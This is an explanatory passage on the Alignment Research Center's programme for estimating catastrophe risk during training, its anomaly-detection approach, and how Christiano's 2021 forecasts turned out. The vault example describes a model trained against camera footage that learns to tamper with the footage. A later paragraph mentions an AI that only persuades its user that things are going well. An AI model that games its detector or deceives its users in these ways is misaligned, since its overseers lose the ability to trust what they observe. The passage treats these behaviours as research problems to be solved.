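*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the whole programme. Developers would watch for new structure as a model trains, use it to improve their estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and train the model to reduce that estimate. They would have to do this during training because a finished network could, in principle, be so scrambled that nobody could find its structure in a reasonable time. The researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

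Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the programme and is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well. The same researcher says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many people at ARC remain optimistic about it.

Better estimates alone would not solve the original problem, because developers also need a way to recognise a catastrophe. A detector based on the vault footage would count only the cases where the footage shows an empty pedestal. Under the plan that raises the chance of tampering to 90%, the thief would still take the diamond 10% of the time, but a perfect estimator would put the probability of footage showing an empty pedestal at 1%. Training the model to reduce that 1% would encourage more tampering.

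The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recognises that a model could fool a less capable detector, but *Competing with sampling* mostly sets this problem aside. According to ARC's 2026 account, it is technically hard to distinguish an AI that really improves things from one that only persuades its user that things are going well. Its author treats this difficulty as part of the question of what to align an AI to, and considers that question the most neglected part of the programme.

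### The 2021 forecasts

ARC's accounts of its work in 2025 and 2026 describe neither a worst-case solution nor a proof that there isn't one, so Christiano's first forecast, a 50% chance that one exists, is unresolved. The lack of a solution so far is modest evidence that none exists. If each year of work had a 10% chance of finding a solution that existed, four years without success would reduce the probability from 50% to about 40%. The reduction should probably be smaller, since ARC spent part of that time on other problems.

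His second forecast, a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change ARC's whole picture of the problem, is easier to assess. A year later, ARC had a more specific plan and could say that it needed a definition of an explanation, a way to find explanations, and a way to use them to detect anomalies. But the plan developed an idea that ARC had already favoured in 2021, and its central concept was still undefined. This looks more like a useful narrowing of the problem than the change Christiano had in mind. He had given a 75% chance of no such change, so the outcome doesn't count against his judgement.

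Christiano and colleagues had also said they were optimistic that, by the end of 2022, they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. They made more progress towards the second. ARC had a definite list of obstacles by then, though in 2026 it still had no formal definition of the kind of explanation it was looking for.
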